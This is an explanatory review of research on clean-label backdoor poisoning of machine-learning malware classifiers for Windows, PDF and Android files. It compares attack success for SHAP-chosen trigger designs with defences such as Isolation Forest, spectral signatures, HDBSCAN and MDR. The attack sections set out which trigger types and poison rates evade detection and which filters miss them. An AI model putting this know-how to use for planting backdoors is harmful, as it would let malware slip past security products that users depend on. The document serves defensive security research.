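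Querying the original model avoids this risk but takes time. SHAP needed 9.1 seconds per Android app on the server that Warnecke and colleagues used, so explaining all 123,453 benign apps in Drebin would take 13 days. Plain gradients, which require access to the neural network, would take about 17 minutes. In 2026, El-Mahmoud and colleagues reported averages of 0.25 to 2 seconds per explanation for their versions of SHAP. An auditor without time to explain every file would have to explain a sample. At a poison rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 files contains no poisoned files about 37% of the time.

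## What did the first study on Windows, PDF and Android files find?

Most work on backdoors in malware classifiers builds on a 2020 paper by Severi and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in August 2021. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first investigation of clean-label backdoors in such classifiers, and researchers have tested several later defences against its attacks.

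### Rare and natural combinations

Adding up a feature's SHAP values over a whole dataset shows how much the feature influences the model's decisions. Severi and colleagues used these totals to choose influential features, from which they built two kinds of trigger.

A rare-combination trigger uses feature values that each appear in some benign file but hardly ever occur together in one. Once the trigger includes three or four features, no real file has all the values. Nearly every training file with the full combination is therefore poisoned and labeled benign, so the training data contains no evidence against treating the combination as a sign of harmless software.

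A natural-combination trigger has values that occur together in many real benign files. In the Windows data, hundreds or thousands of files matched such a trigger, even when it had 32 features. These values already push the model towards "benign", and poisoning strengthens that effect.

Poisoned files are easier to detect when the trigger is a rare combination, because they resemble one another and little else. A neural network trained on clean data often classified almost all benign files carrying such a trigger as malware, contradicting their labels. With natural combinations, the network's accuracy on benign files changed by only about 0.3 percentage points. A defender who removed every file matching a natural combination would also lose a lot of legitimate software.

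### Windows files with a free choice of features

In the first experiments on EMBER, the researchers could change any feature to any value found in the benign training files. They poisoned between 0.25% and 2% of the 600,000 training files, retrained the model, and measured how much triggered malware it still caught. The table shows results for LightGBM at a poison rate of 1%. The two rare-combination versions differ in how the researchers chose the values. The last column comes from a later experiment in which they could change only 17 features.

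| Trigger | 4 features | 8 features | 16 features | 17 features alterable in real files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combination, version A | 40.3% | 2.8% | 0.02% | 55.8% |
| Rare combination, version B | 30.9% | 14.9% | 0.17% | 59.4% |
| Natural combination | 54.3% | 23.7% | 0.06% | 83.2% |

With the most effective eight-feature trigger, the model caught under 3% of triggered malware. Even at a poison rate of 0.25%, it caught only 31%. Rare combinations were more effective than natural ones at four and eight features, but at 16 features the model missed almost all malware carrying any of the three triggers.

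EmberNN, the neural network, was harder to backdoor. At the same poison rate and with a 16-feature trigger, it still caught 34% to 37% of malware when the combination was rare and 11% when it was natural. Larger triggers worked better, but more poison did not always help the attack. Raising the poison rate from 0.5% to 2% increased the share of malware caught with version A from 21% to 54%, the reverse of the pattern for LightGBM.

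The backdoors barely changed accuracy on clean files. LightGBM's accuracy and false-positive rate changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. EmberNN's accuracy stayed close to its original 99.11% in most cases, and its false-positive rate rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. A vendor checking either model on held-out files would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. But in a product held to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an increase as large as EmberNN's would double or triple false alarms.

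The attacker did not need the exact model or all of the training data. A natural-combination trigger designed with EmberNN reduced LightGBM's detection of triggered malware by about 82 percentage points. Designing a trigger with only 20% of the training data changed the result by about four points compared with using all of it.

### Triggers that fit in real files

Changing a program is harder than changing its feature values directly, because the program has to keep working. Most EMBER features are hashed, which makes them extremely difficult to set to a chosen value, and many of the others depend on one another. That left 17 features that the researchers could reliably control in arbitrary Windows programs.

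The attack was much less effective under this restriction, although Severi and colleagues describe the drop as slight. LightGBM caught almost no malware carrying 16 freely chosen features, but 56% to 83% of malware carrying the 17 alterable ones. The backdoor was still serious, since at worst the model missed over 40% of the malware it used to detect. Doubling the poison rate to 2% brought the results close to those of the unrestricted attack at 1%.

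In another test, the researchers estimated the SHAP values by querying the model, and LightGBM caught 44.6% on average. They call this attacker slightly weaker than one with access to the model, but the comparable detection rate in the table for an attacker with access is 55.8%, which would make the attacker without access stronger. Results in this setting probably vary quite a bit between runs, so a ten-point rise in detection may not mean that a defence worked.

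The weakest attacker in the study could alter only the 17 features, had 20% of the data, designed the trigger on a different model and used a natural combination. Detection fell by about 11 points at a poison rate of 1% and about 40 points at 4%. These rates would be hard to achieve in practice, because 1% is 100,000 poisoned programs for a vendor that trains on ten million files.

The researchers also applied triggers to 100 benign and 100 malicious programs and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated machine used to detect malicious behaviour. Every successfully altered benign program still looked benign, and two commercial antivirus products didn't change their verdicts on any of them. This supports the assumption that altered harmless files keep their benign labels.

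The alterations worked less well on malware. The sandbox still detected malicious behaviour in 61% to 66% of the successfully altered samples, compared with 93% of the originals. Some of the rest had presumably stopped working, though the sandbox ran each program for only two minutes and could have missed malicious behaviour in others. The tool couldn't alter some files at all, so 44 to 47 of the original 100 malware samples were usable in the end. An attacker can discard the failures or write malware to suit the trigger, so these losses make the attack harder but don't prevent it.

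### PDF and Android files

For the other two file types, Severi and colleagues used natural-combination triggers with 30 features. On Contagio, the random forest detected an average of 21.09% of triggered PDF malware at a poison rate of 1.5%. On Drebin, the linear SVM detected an average of 42.9% of triggered Android malware at a poison rate of 2%. The SVM's accuracy on clean apps fell by no more than 0.03 percentage points on average, and its false-positive rate changed by less than 0.08 points.

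The PDF results varied widely between runs at low poison rates. Contagio has only 10,000 files, so a poison rate of 1% means at most 100 poisoned files, and the results depend more on which files those are. Bugs in the editing tool added to the variation by making it apply triggers inconsistently. The researchers had to drop five of the 35 features the tool was supposed to support and use only files it had altered correctly. The PDF results are therefore good evidence that a backdoor is possible, but they don't reliably show how much poisoned data it requires.

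Researchers still use Contagio to study backdoors. The *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, run by the US standards institute NIST, includes a public set of 120 PDF classifiers trained on Contagio features. Half of them contain a backdoor, and participants develop software to identify which ones.

Most of the roughly 545,000 features in Drebin, the Android dataset, appear in too few apps for anyone to judge their influence reliably. The researchers therefore reduced the set to 991 features, trained a LightGBM surrogate on those, and computed SHAP values on the surrogate. They then poisoned the full dataset, adding features but never removing any so that the apps would keep working.

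The type of feature also matters. A numerical feature in EMBER may have thousands of possible values, many of which appear in few files. A yes/no feature has only two values, so a distinctive pattern usually takes more features. Tian and colleagues tested neural networks on both kinds of data and found that trigger size mattered more on Drebin, the Android dataset. They attribute EMBER's vulnerability to its huge range of values and Drebin's to the sparsity of its features.

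The SVM probably also limited the attack. Decision trees can learn a separate rule for files with the whole trigger, but a linear model can only change the weight of each feature. If the trigger's 30 weights add up to −1.5 after poisoning, malware that would otherwise score 1 drops below zero and passes as benign, but malware that would score 2 is still caught. A linear model is therefore more likely to keep catching the most obvious malware.

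These explanations are plausible, but the study can't separate them because the model, poison rate and number of files all changed along with the file type. The lower detection rate for PDFs doesn't show that PDF classifiers are easier to backdoor than Android ones.

### Triggers that work without poisoning

Influential features can change a classification even in an unpoisoned model. Tian and colleagues tested this by adding the 2020 study's types of trigger to malware and running it through clean neural networks. On EMBER, the clean network caught all the malware whose triggers were rare combinations of features. When the triggers were natural combinations, it caught only 44% with four features and 19% with 16. On a newer set of Android apps, some malware with each kind of trigger evaded the clean network, which caught 1% to 13% when the trigger had 32 features.

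*Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem on EMBER. It reports detection rates for triggered malware of 3.42% with poisoning and 3.57% in a case without it.

Part of what the 2020 study measured may therefore have been plain evasion. Its results for natural combinations on EmberNN also suggest this. With 16 features, the network detected 11.7% of triggered malware at a poison rate of 0.5% and 10.6% at 2%. If poisoning had caused most of the missed detections, quadrupling the poison rate should have lowered detection by more.

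A sanitisation method could remove every poisoned file and still appear to fail, because it cannot restore detection that a clean model never had. Studies of defences therefore need to report how a clean model handles the same triggered malware. But the problem may be smaller for realistic attackers. When Tian and colleagues restricted the Android triggers to a limited set of features and designed them on separate data, most of the evasion that occurred without poisoning disappeared.

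### Old data and a newer test

Severi and colleagues list the attacker's knowledge of the feature set as a limitation of their study. The study's data are also old. Drebin's malware dates from August 2010 to October 2012, and EMBER's first version contains files from 2017 or earlier. Joyce and colleagues built EMBER2024 from files first uploaded between September 2023 and December 2024 because older collections lack newer kinds of malware and attack techniques.

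In 2026, Utomo and colleagues repeated the attack on newer Windows data. They poisoned 1% of a 20% sample of each training set, used 17 to 19 features, and tested the same three types of trigger on LightGBM. When they randomly chose which benign files to poison, as the 2020 study had, the model detected about 22% to 53% of triggered malware on EMBER 2018 but 84% to 93% on the 64-bit Windows files in EMBER2024.

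The classifier was still vulnerable when trained on newer data. When the team selected which benign files to poison instead of picking them at random, the model caught only 1% to 28% of malware carrying the trigger on EMBER2024, and about 1% for both rare-combination triggers. The low success of random poisoning on recent files is therefore weak evidence of how a more careful attacker would do. The team changed only the files' numerical features and did not build working programs, so the effect in practice could be smaller.

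### Narrowing the search to influential features

The comparison between 16 freely chosen features and 17 alterable ones is also useful to defenders. The triggers were almost the same size and the poison rate was identical, but the freely chosen features were far more effective, presumably in part because only the unrestricted attacker could use the most influential features. Severi and colleagues wrote more generally in 2024 that triggers which ignore relevant features usually fail. They cite earlier experiments on network traffic, so the evidence is less direct for malware.

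If effective triggers tend to use influential features, a defender can concentrate on those. EMBER's 2,351 features form about 2.8 million pairs, but the 32 most influential ones form only 496. For this reason, Severi and colleagues used a reduced set of 32 features in their 2020 tests of defences. The defender also doesn't need to know which model the attacker used. Triggers designed on one model worked on another, which suggests that different models rely on many of the same features.

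A fixed list of the most influential features could still miss part of a trigger. An attacker working with real files can use only the features that those files allow, and some of these may rank well below the top 32. A defender can also rank the features that outsiders can realistically control and add the highest-ranked ones to the list. Even the longer list would offer little protection against triggers that don't depend on influential features, which later studies have produced.

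## Does filtering on the most important features find the poison?

The simplest defence in this family uses feature importance only to choose which features to inspect. The defender ranks the features, keeps the top 32, and searches the files labelled benign for any that look unusual or cluster together on those features. The defender then deletes the suspect files and retrains the model. Severi and colleagues tried three versions of this defence in 2020, assuming that the defender has the poisoned training data and a small set of clean files, and knows that the attacker will target the most relevant features.

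Filtering on the most important features can keep the trigger's features if they were already important, even though a trigger in 1% of files barely changes a feature's average SHAP value.

The 2020 study calls the 32 features the "most important" ones without naming the measure. Its description of the attacks mentions two possible measures: how often and how cleanly a tree model splits the data on a feature, and the feature's total absolute SHAP value. The results below are therefore evidence for filtering on important features, but we can learn little from them about SHAP in particular. In a later study of the problem, in 2024, Severi and colleagues ranked features by decision-tree entropy, which measures how well a feature separates the two classes, rather than by SHAP.

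### Isolation Forest

Isolation Forest builds many random trees. For each tree, it draws a small sample of files, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest. It splits each part the same way until every file is alone or the files left together are identical. A file far from the others is usually alone after a few splits, while a file in a crowded region takes many. Liu (2017), in *Anomaly detection using isolation*, attributes this to anomalies being few and different from normal data.

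The anomaly score of a file $x$ is

$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(m)},$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the file, $m$ is the number of files in each tree's sample, and $c(m)$ is the average number of splits one would expect in a random tree of that size. The default in the software library scikit-learn is 100 trees with 256 files each, which makes $c(m)$ about 10.2. A file that takes 10.2 splits on average scores 0.5, and a file that takes five scores 0.71. Scores close to 1 indicate anomalies.

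A method meant for isolated outliers can find thousands of similar poisoned files because it uses small samples. If 2% of the benign-labelled files are poisoned, a sample of 256 contains about five of them. Those five share the same unusual values, so one or two splits can separate the group from the rest, and just a few more can separate its members from each other.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed the second method for image classifiers. The defender first trains a neural network on the suspect data. For each class, the defender then collects the network's internal representation $R(x_i)$ of every image, a row of numbers taken from one of the later layers, and subtracts the class average $\bar R$. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, gives the direction $v$ along which these centred rows vary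 most. The outlier score of an image is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i=\bigl((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\bigr)^2.$$

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains.

The method works if the poison creates the direction of greatest variation. All the poisoned images carry the same trigger, and a network that has learned the backdoor responds strongly to it, so the representations of these images shift in the same direction. In one experiment, adding poisoned pictures of cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value, a measure of variation along the main direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

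Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the two groups separate. If $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the averages of the clean and poisoned groups, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that

$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 2% poison, the condition requires a squared distance of at least $300\sigma^2$. If the defender scales every feature to a variance of 1 and the trigger shifts 17 of them equally, each would have to shift by at least 4.2 standard deviations to meet it. Rare values might lie that far out, but values typical of benign software seldom do. The method can still succeed with smaller shifts, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary and its constants are somewhat arbitrary.

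Malware data lack two advantages that the image experiments had. First, the poisoned images had wrong labels, such as planes labelled as birds, so they differed from the rest of their class even without the trigger, whereas clean-label poison consists of benign files in the benign class. Second, the image method relied on the network's learned representation. When Tran and colleagues applied the method directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. A tree model such as LightGBM has no such representation, so Severi's team applied the method directly to the 32 features and deleted the 15% of benign files with the highest scores.

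### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN groups files by density, and the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of groups. The hdbscan library's documentation divides the method into five steps. The program first measures how far each file is from its *k*-th nearest neighbour, and treats each file as at least that far from every other file. This pushes files in sparse regions further away from everything else. Next it links all the files into a single tree, using the shortest links possible. It then cuts the links from longest to shortest, which splits the tree into a hierarchy of smaller and smaller groups. To simplify the hierarchy, it treats any files that split off in a group below a minimum cluster size as having dropped out of the larger cluster. Finally it keeps the clusters that last over the widest range of distances and labels all remaining files as noise.

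Severi's team expected the poisoned files to form one unusually tight cluster. They set the minimum cluster size to 3,000 files, 1% of the benign class, and computed silhouette scores, which compare a file's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other one. They then deleted files from each cluster with a probability that depended on the cluster's score. Some of the study's own attacks used only 1,500 poisoned files, too few to meet that minimum on their own.

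### What the filters removed from EMBER

The tests used 6,000 poisoned files, or 2% of the benign class, and triggers limited to the 17 alterable features. In the table, recall means poison recall, and precision is the share of removed files that were poisoned. The last column gives the share of triggered malware that the model caught after retraining, with the figure before filtering in brackets. The rare-combination rows show version B of that trigger.

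| Model and trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Clean files removed | Recall | Precision | Triggered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, rare combination | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 100% | 34.9% | 99.2% (59.4%) |
| | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 63.8% | 3.6% | 74.2% (59.4%) |
| | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 16.0% | 2.1% | 71.2% (59.4%) |
| LightGBM, natural combination | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 3.4% | 2.2% | 83.7% (83.2%) |
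| | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 26.8% | 1.4% | 84.3% (83.2%) |
| | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 5.5% | 0.7% | 79.3% (83.2%) |
| EmberNN, rare combination | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 14,512 | 100% | 29.3% | 99.99% (41.0%) |
| | HDBSCAN | 3,075 | 137,597 | 51.3% | 2.2% | 35.1% (41.0%) |
| | Spectral signatures | 906 | 45,000 | 15.1% | 2.0% | 64.1% (41.0%) |
| EmberNN, natural combination | Isolation Forest | 175 | 13,289 | 2.9% | 1.3% | 80.3% (84.6%) |
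| | HDBSCAN | 1,610 | 120,401 | 26.8% | 1.3% | 89.5% (84.6%) |
| | Spectral signatures | 904 | 45,000 | 15.1% | 2.0% | 96.9% (84.6%) |

In this test, spectral signatures did no better than deleting benign files at random. Since 2% of the benign files are poisoned, random deletion has a precision of about 2%, and deleting 15% of the benign class removes about 900 poisoned files. Spectral signatures removed between 904 and 962 in three of the four cases and only 328 in the other.

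HDBSCAN did somewhat better against the rare combination on LightGBM, where it removed 64% of the poison by deleting about 35% of the benign class. In the other cases its recall was close to chance or below it. Severi and colleagues note that the dense groups an attack creates are hard to distinguish from those that occur naturally in benign software.

Isolation Forest did far better than the other methods against rare combinations. It found every poisoned file while deleting 6% to 7% of the benign class, and the retrained models caught over 99% of triggered malware. It also found all 6,000 poisoned files for version A of the trigger, on both models. About a third of the files it removed were poisoned, which is a workable proportion for an analyst. An analyst who went through the 17,184 files deleted in the first test would probably notice that 6,000 shared the same values in a set of features,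 and so identify the trigger.

The precision may be higher than the table shows. For spectral signatures, the reported number of clean files removed is always 45,000 or 44,999, however much poison the method removed. Since 45,000 is exactly 15% of the 300,000 files in the benign class, the count probably includes the poisoned files. If the same is true for Isolation Forest, it removed 5,184 clean files in the first test and its precision was 54%.

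According to the published count, Isolation Forest deleted nearly 4% of the benign class in the first test. The study doesn't report false-positive rates after retraining, so the effect of losing those files is unknown.

The share of malware caught after retraining can be a misleading measure of a filter. HDBSCAN removed half the rare-combination poison from EmberNN's training set, but the retrained network caught less triggered malware than before. Spectral signatures removed natural-combination poison at about the rate expected by chance, yet detection rose from 85% to 97%. EmberNN had already behaved erratically in the attack experiments, where more poison sometimes weakened the backdoor, and deleting tens of thousands of clean files also changes what a model learns. Poison recall compared with chance is more dependable here, except when a filter removes all the poison and detection returns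 to almost 100%, as with Isolation Forest.

### Why the filter needs a short list of features

Isolation Forest succeeded only on the reduced feature set. When Severi and colleagues ran it on all of EMBER's features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. It found none of the poisoned files in Drebin and 12.5% of those in Contagio.

Much of the difference arises because the trees choose features at random. Among 2,351 features, a split has less than a 1% chance of using one of the trigger's 17, and the chance of using at least one over eight splits is about 6%. If the defender keeps only 32 features and eight of them belong to the trigger, each split has a one in four chance of using a trigger feature, and the chance over eight splits rises to 90%. The poisoned files are equally unusual in both cases, but when all the features are kept, most trees never split on the ones that make those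 files unusual.

The PDF and Android figures are harder to interpret. The study's attacks on those file types used natural-combination triggers, which Isolation Forest also missed on EMBER's reduced set, so the number of features may not have been the main problem. Contagio has only 135 features, and its trigger covered 30 of them. The study reports no reduced-set results for either file type, so the success with 32 features applies only to Windows files.

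The filter would also do worse if few of the trigger's features ranked in the top 32, but that didn't happen in the EMBER tests, even though the attacker was restricted to 17 features. In 2024, Severi and colleagues described their earlier filters as ineffective outside a model's own representation of the data. That description fits the results for spectral signatures and clustering better than those for Isolation Forest.

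### Triggers that look normal

Against the natural-combination trigger, Isolation Forest removed 204 of 6,000 poisoned files from LightGBM's training set and 175 from EmberNN's. To do this, it deleted 3% of the benign class for LightGBM and 4.5% for EmberNN, so deleting files at random would have worked about as well.

Tuning is unlikely to fix this. Isolation Forest scores a file by how easily it can be separated from the others, and a natural combination, by definition, matches many legitimate files. The poisoned files therefore sit among many similar ones, and nothing in the 32 columns distinguishes them from legitimate files with the same values. A defender needs other evidence, such as how the model behaves on a group of files, which is why one later defence combines clustering with measurements of the model's loss.

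The miss did limited damage in this experiment because the natural-combination trigger was weak on LightGBM, which still caught 83% of the malware carrying it. But natural combinations were highly effective in the 2020 study's unrestricted attack and in later tests, so a filter that misses them could leave dangerous poison in the data.

### The same filter on newer data

In 2026 experiments on EMBER 2018 and EMBER2024, Utomo and colleagues also measured how poison recall changes when a trigger uses the same features with different values. With 1% of each training sample poisoned, they applied the three filters to 32 selected features. They do not specify how they ranked those features, but they chose the trigger's features from a SHAP ranking. If the 32 features came from the same ranking, they exposed more of the trigger than a real defender could count on.

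The table gives Isolation Forest's poison recall. In the "random" columns, the team poisoned randomly chosen benign files. In the "selected" columns, it poisoned benign files that resembled malware.

| Trigger | EMBER 2018, random | EMBER 2018, selected | EMBER2024, random | EMBER2024, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combination, version A | 100% | 99.71% | 100% | 100% |
| Rare combination, version B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
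| Natural combination | 0.08% | 0.00% | 1.23% | 2.57% |

This repeats the 2020 result on files that are several years newer, with a different sample and different filter settings. The team had set Isolation Forest to remove 2% of the files, so removing files at random would have caught about 2% of the poison. On EMBER 2018, the filter did far worse than random removal. Files that carry a natural combination are apparently more typical than the average benign file, so a method that deletes the least typical files will tend to keep them.

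The team tested eight kinds of trigger values. Isolation Forest removed at least 78% of the poison in every setting for four of them, but never more than 30% for the other four. All the triggers whose values occur together in benign files were in this second group. If the filter finds no poison, a defender therefore has good evidence against the first group of triggers but almost none against the second.

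Recall also had little to do with how often the attack succeeded. On EMBER2024 with random files, Isolation Forest removed all the rare-combination poison, but those attacks succeeded only about 15% of the time. It removed almost none of the natural-combination poison, which had an attack success rate of 47% on EMBER 2018 with random files, and of 87% and 72% on the two datasets with selected files. The pattern from 2020, in which the poison that the filter missed was also the least effective, therefore does not hold in general.

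The other two filters did better than in 2020 against rare combinations. With selected files, spectral signatures removed 59% to 98% of the poison while deleting only 2% of the files, compared with 16% at best in the earlier study. A likely reason is that Utomo's team standardised the features first, a step the 2020 paper does not mention. Without it, a feature such as file size, which runs into the millions, can dominate the direction of greatest variation and mask features with small values. A defender should therefore scale file features before concluding that spectral signatures fail on them.

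HDBSCAN removed 64% to 77% of the rare-combination poison. It also removed 27% to 44% of the poison for two other kinds of trigger that Isolation Forest mostly missed, while spectral signatures removed at most 10%. HDBSCAN could usefully complement Isolation Forest if it doesn't also remove too many clean files. In 2020 it reached similar recall by deleting a third or more of the benign class. The 2026 paper doesn't report how many clean files were removed, so we can't tell whether the new settings avoided this.

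The same gap affects the results for Isolation Forest. The samples from EMBER 2018 contained 60,000 benign-labelled files, 1,200 of them poisoned. If the team ran the filter on those files only, as in 2020, a 2% limit allowed it to delete exactly 1,200. A recall of 100% would then mean perfect precision as well, but only because the limit matched the amount of poison, which a real defender doesn't know. With twice as much poison, the same limit would leave at least half of it in place, and with none, the filter would still delete 1,200 legitimate files. The original spectral signatures method also needs an estimate of the amount of poison, since Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender thinks likely.

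Utomo's team altered no real programs, tested only LightGBM at one poison rate, and repeated each condition three times. The main tables cover Isolation Forest, and results for the other filters are given as ranges. Recall figures near 0% and 100% hardly varied between runs, so three runs are enough for those, but one intermediate figure averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 19 points. The paper reports attack success and poison recall separately, but doesn't show how much triggered malware a model would catch after retraining on the filtered data.

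## How does MDR use SHAP to remove poisoned samples?

*Make Data Reliable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a paper at the security conference ACSAC, introduced MDR. The method looks for feature values that many files share, that push a model strongly towards "benign", and that make the model miss malware when the defender copies them into malicious files. It therefore uses the model's behaviour as well as the files' feature values. Outlier filters use only the feature values, so they miss poisoned files whose values look ordinary.

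MDR is a response to the weaknesses of earlier defences. Defences that examine the trained model came from computer vision, worked only on deep neural networks, and assumed that the attacker could change labels. Filters for the training data performed poorly and did not identify the trigger. MDR tries to recover the trigger, which a defender could then look for in later uploads.

### From SHAP values to groups of files

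MDR first drops every feature with low variance. A feature with nearly the same value in all files does little to identify the poisoned ones, and keeping it would make unrelated files look alike.

This step could work poorly on Android data. A yes/no feature that is present in 1% of files has a variance of 0.0099, so a cut-off of 0.01, for example, would discard it and any rarer feature. Tian, Kong and colleagues (2025) found in *Density Boosts Everything* that only 0.1% of their Drebin-style features appeared in at least 1% of apps. A cut-off at that level would discard nearly the whole feature set, possibly including the trigger, which the deployed model might still use. Wang's team tested MDR on Windows and PDF files, so its results don't show how well this step works on Android.

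Next, the defender trains a surrogate on the suspect data and computes SHAP values for each sample. MDR keeps a list of the feature-value pairs that push that sample strongly towards "benign". If $D_i$ is the list for sample $i$, the similarity of two samples is the number of pairs their lists share:

$$\text{similarity}(i,j)=|D_i\cap D_j|.$$

Two files share a feature-value pair only if both the feature and its value match. If two files look benign because of their size but their sizes differ, they don't share a pair for that feature. Poisoned files all carry the same trigger values, so they should share more pairs than clean files usually do.

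This step depends on the cutoff for "strongly", as the three-feature model shows. In a poisoned benign file, with typical malware as the baseline, the absence of A had an attribution of −0.533 and each trigger feature had −0.133. If the list includes all three, two poisoned files share three pairs, while a poisoned file and an ordinary benign file share only the absence of A. But if "strongly" means −0.2 or lower, the list excludes the trigger features and the poisoned files look like any other benign file. A trigger with many features is especially easy to miss this way.

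The trigger is easier to see in poisoned files that otherwise resemble malware. If a benign file contains A as well as the trigger, the model classifies it as benign only because of the trigger, and t1 and t2 each get −0.4 against the same baseline. Some of the most successful attacks that Utomo and colleagues tested used malware-like benign files. SHAP might therefore expose the poison best in those attacks, but this is a prediction from a toy model, and their experiments did not include MDR.

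MDR then builds a graph in which each sample is a node and the similarity of two samples is the weight of the edge between them. The Louvain algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with more weight between them than one would expect by chance. It looks for a division with a high modularity,

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[w_{ij}-\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j),$$

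where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between samples $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of the edges at $i$, and $m$ is the total weight in the graph. The last factor is 1 if the two samples are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with every sample in its own community and moves samples to neighbouring communities whenever that raises $Q$. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process until no move helps.

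In an invented example, two poisoned files share eight pairs, two clean files share three, and each poisoned file shares one pair with each clean file. The total weight is 15, and the edges add up to 10 at each poisoned file and 5 at each clean one. The expected weight between the poisoned files is 10 × 10 / (2 × 15), or 3.3, but the actual weight is 8. Between the clean files, the expected weight is 0.8 and the actual weight is 3. Between a poisoned and a clean file, the expected weight is 1.7 and the actual weight is only 1. The best division therefore puts the poisoned files in one community and the clean files in another, which gives a modularity of 0.18, compared with 0 for a single community.

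The clean files also form a community in this example, and the modularity doesn't show which of the two contains the poison. Real benign software has many groups like this, such as programs that share a compiler or a publisher.

The graph can also become very large. The 300,000 benign files in EMBER's training set form about 45 billion pairs. The code for *Make Data Reliable* comes with the specifications of a computer with 96 gigabytes of memory, which is about two bytes per pair. A defender with a similar computer and a training set of that size would have to leave out most of the edges or work on part of the data at a time.

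### Finding the suspicious community

To find the community that contains the poison, MDR takes the feature-value pairs that connect the members of each community and writes them into the feature vectors of known malware. It then runs the model on the altered vectors and treats the community whose pairs give the lowest malware scores as the suspect. Wang and colleagues reason that a trigger pushes the model towards "benign" strongly enough to keep its effect despite the malicious features around it. They call such values "anti-perturbation elements".

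SHAP and the graph thus produce a short list of combinations to test directly on malware. In the three-feature model, adding t1 and t2 to malware hides it, but so does removing A, the only sign of malware. The test can therefore give a misleading result if the pairs copied into malware include ones common to benign files in general. This problem should be less severe with real malware, which usually has more than one suspicious feature.

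Legitimate communities can also lower malware scores without any poisoning. In a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, a clean neural network on EMBER missed more than half of the malware to which they had added natural-combination triggers. Since MDR ranks the communities against one another, the poisoned one has to lower the scores more than any legitimate one does. A defender could check the result by training another model without the suspect community. If malware with the same values still evades the new model, poisoning in that community is probably not the cause.

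### Recovering the trigger

A suspect community may contain clean files, and some poisoned files may have ended up elsewhere. MDR therefore doesn't simply delete the community. It searches for the combination of values that is most characteristic of it, using the score

$$\text{score}(t)=\frac{\text{number of files with combination } t \text{ inside the suspect community}}{\text{number of files with combination } t \text{ outside it}}.$$

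The search starts with an empty trigger and a best score of zero. MDR slides a window along the list of anti-perturbation elements and scores the possible combinations of the elements inside it. If the highest score exceeds the best so far, MDR adds that combination to the trigger. The window keeps the search manageable, since 17 elements have 131,071 possible combinations and 30 have more than a billion.

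The table shows an invented example with 600 files in the suspect community.

| Feature values | Files inside the community | Files outside it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common benign pattern | 500 | 9,000 | 0.06 |
| One trigger value | 590 | 5,900 | 0.10 |
| Two trigger values | 590 | 200 | 2.95 |
| Complete trigger | 590 | 2 | 295 |

A single trigger value scores barely higher than the common benign pattern because thousands of clean files have it too. The score rises steeply as the combination includes more of the trigger's values, and MDR ends up with the whole trigger.

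MDR then deletes every file that carries the trigger, inside or outside the community. If all 592 such files are poisoned, this removes all the poison and keeps the ten files in the community that lack the trigger. Deleting the community instead would have removed those ten files and left two poisoned files in the training set.

The result depends on whether MDR recovers the right combination. If it stopped at two trigger values in this example, it would delete 198 clean files along with the poisoned ones. If it added an unrelated value that only 80% of the poisoned files had, it would miss about 118 poisoned files. The score is also undefined when a combination never occurs outside the community. That will be common with rare-combination triggers, but it can also happen by chance when a combination appears in only three files, so a practical version needs a rule for this case and a minimum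 number of files that must contain the combination.

Natural combinations are harder to handle. Suppose another 1,000 legitimate files outside the community match the trigger. The score falls to 590/1,002, or 0.59, which is still about ten times that of the common benign pattern. Those files might well join the suspect community instead, because they share the trigger's values, and the score would then be 1,590/2, or 795. MDR could identify the trigger in both cases, which Isolation Forest cannot do, but it would also delete the 1,000 legitimate files.

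### Results on EMBER and Contagio

According to the abstract of *Make Data Reliable*, MDR removed more than 99.0% of the poisoned samples while keeping the false-positive rate below 0.1%, across different datasets and attack conditions. This false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that MDR removes, not the malware classifier's false-positive rate.

The team poisoned EMBER and Contagio using two strategies from the 2020 study by Severi and colleagues, called "independent" and "combined" in the published code for *Make Data Reliable*. The independent strategy chooses each value separately, which tends to produce a rare-combination trigger, while the combined strategy produces a natural-combination one. MDR's tests on EMBER therefore covered both kinds. Judging by the names of the data folders, the triggers had 8 and 17 features on EMBER and 16 on the PDF files.

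The result for natural combinations is the most valuable if it holds up, because Isolation Forest removed only about 3% of these poisoned samples in the 2020 study. But it is hard to reconcile with the low false-positive rate. In a full EMBER training set, 0.1% of the benign files is 300 files. Severi's team found that hundreds or thousands of benign files matched their natural-combination triggers, and MDR deletes every file that matches. The two findings are compatible if the trigger in the MDR test matched few clean files, or if the test used a smaller dataset. Anyone repeating the experiment should start by counting the clean files that match the trigger.

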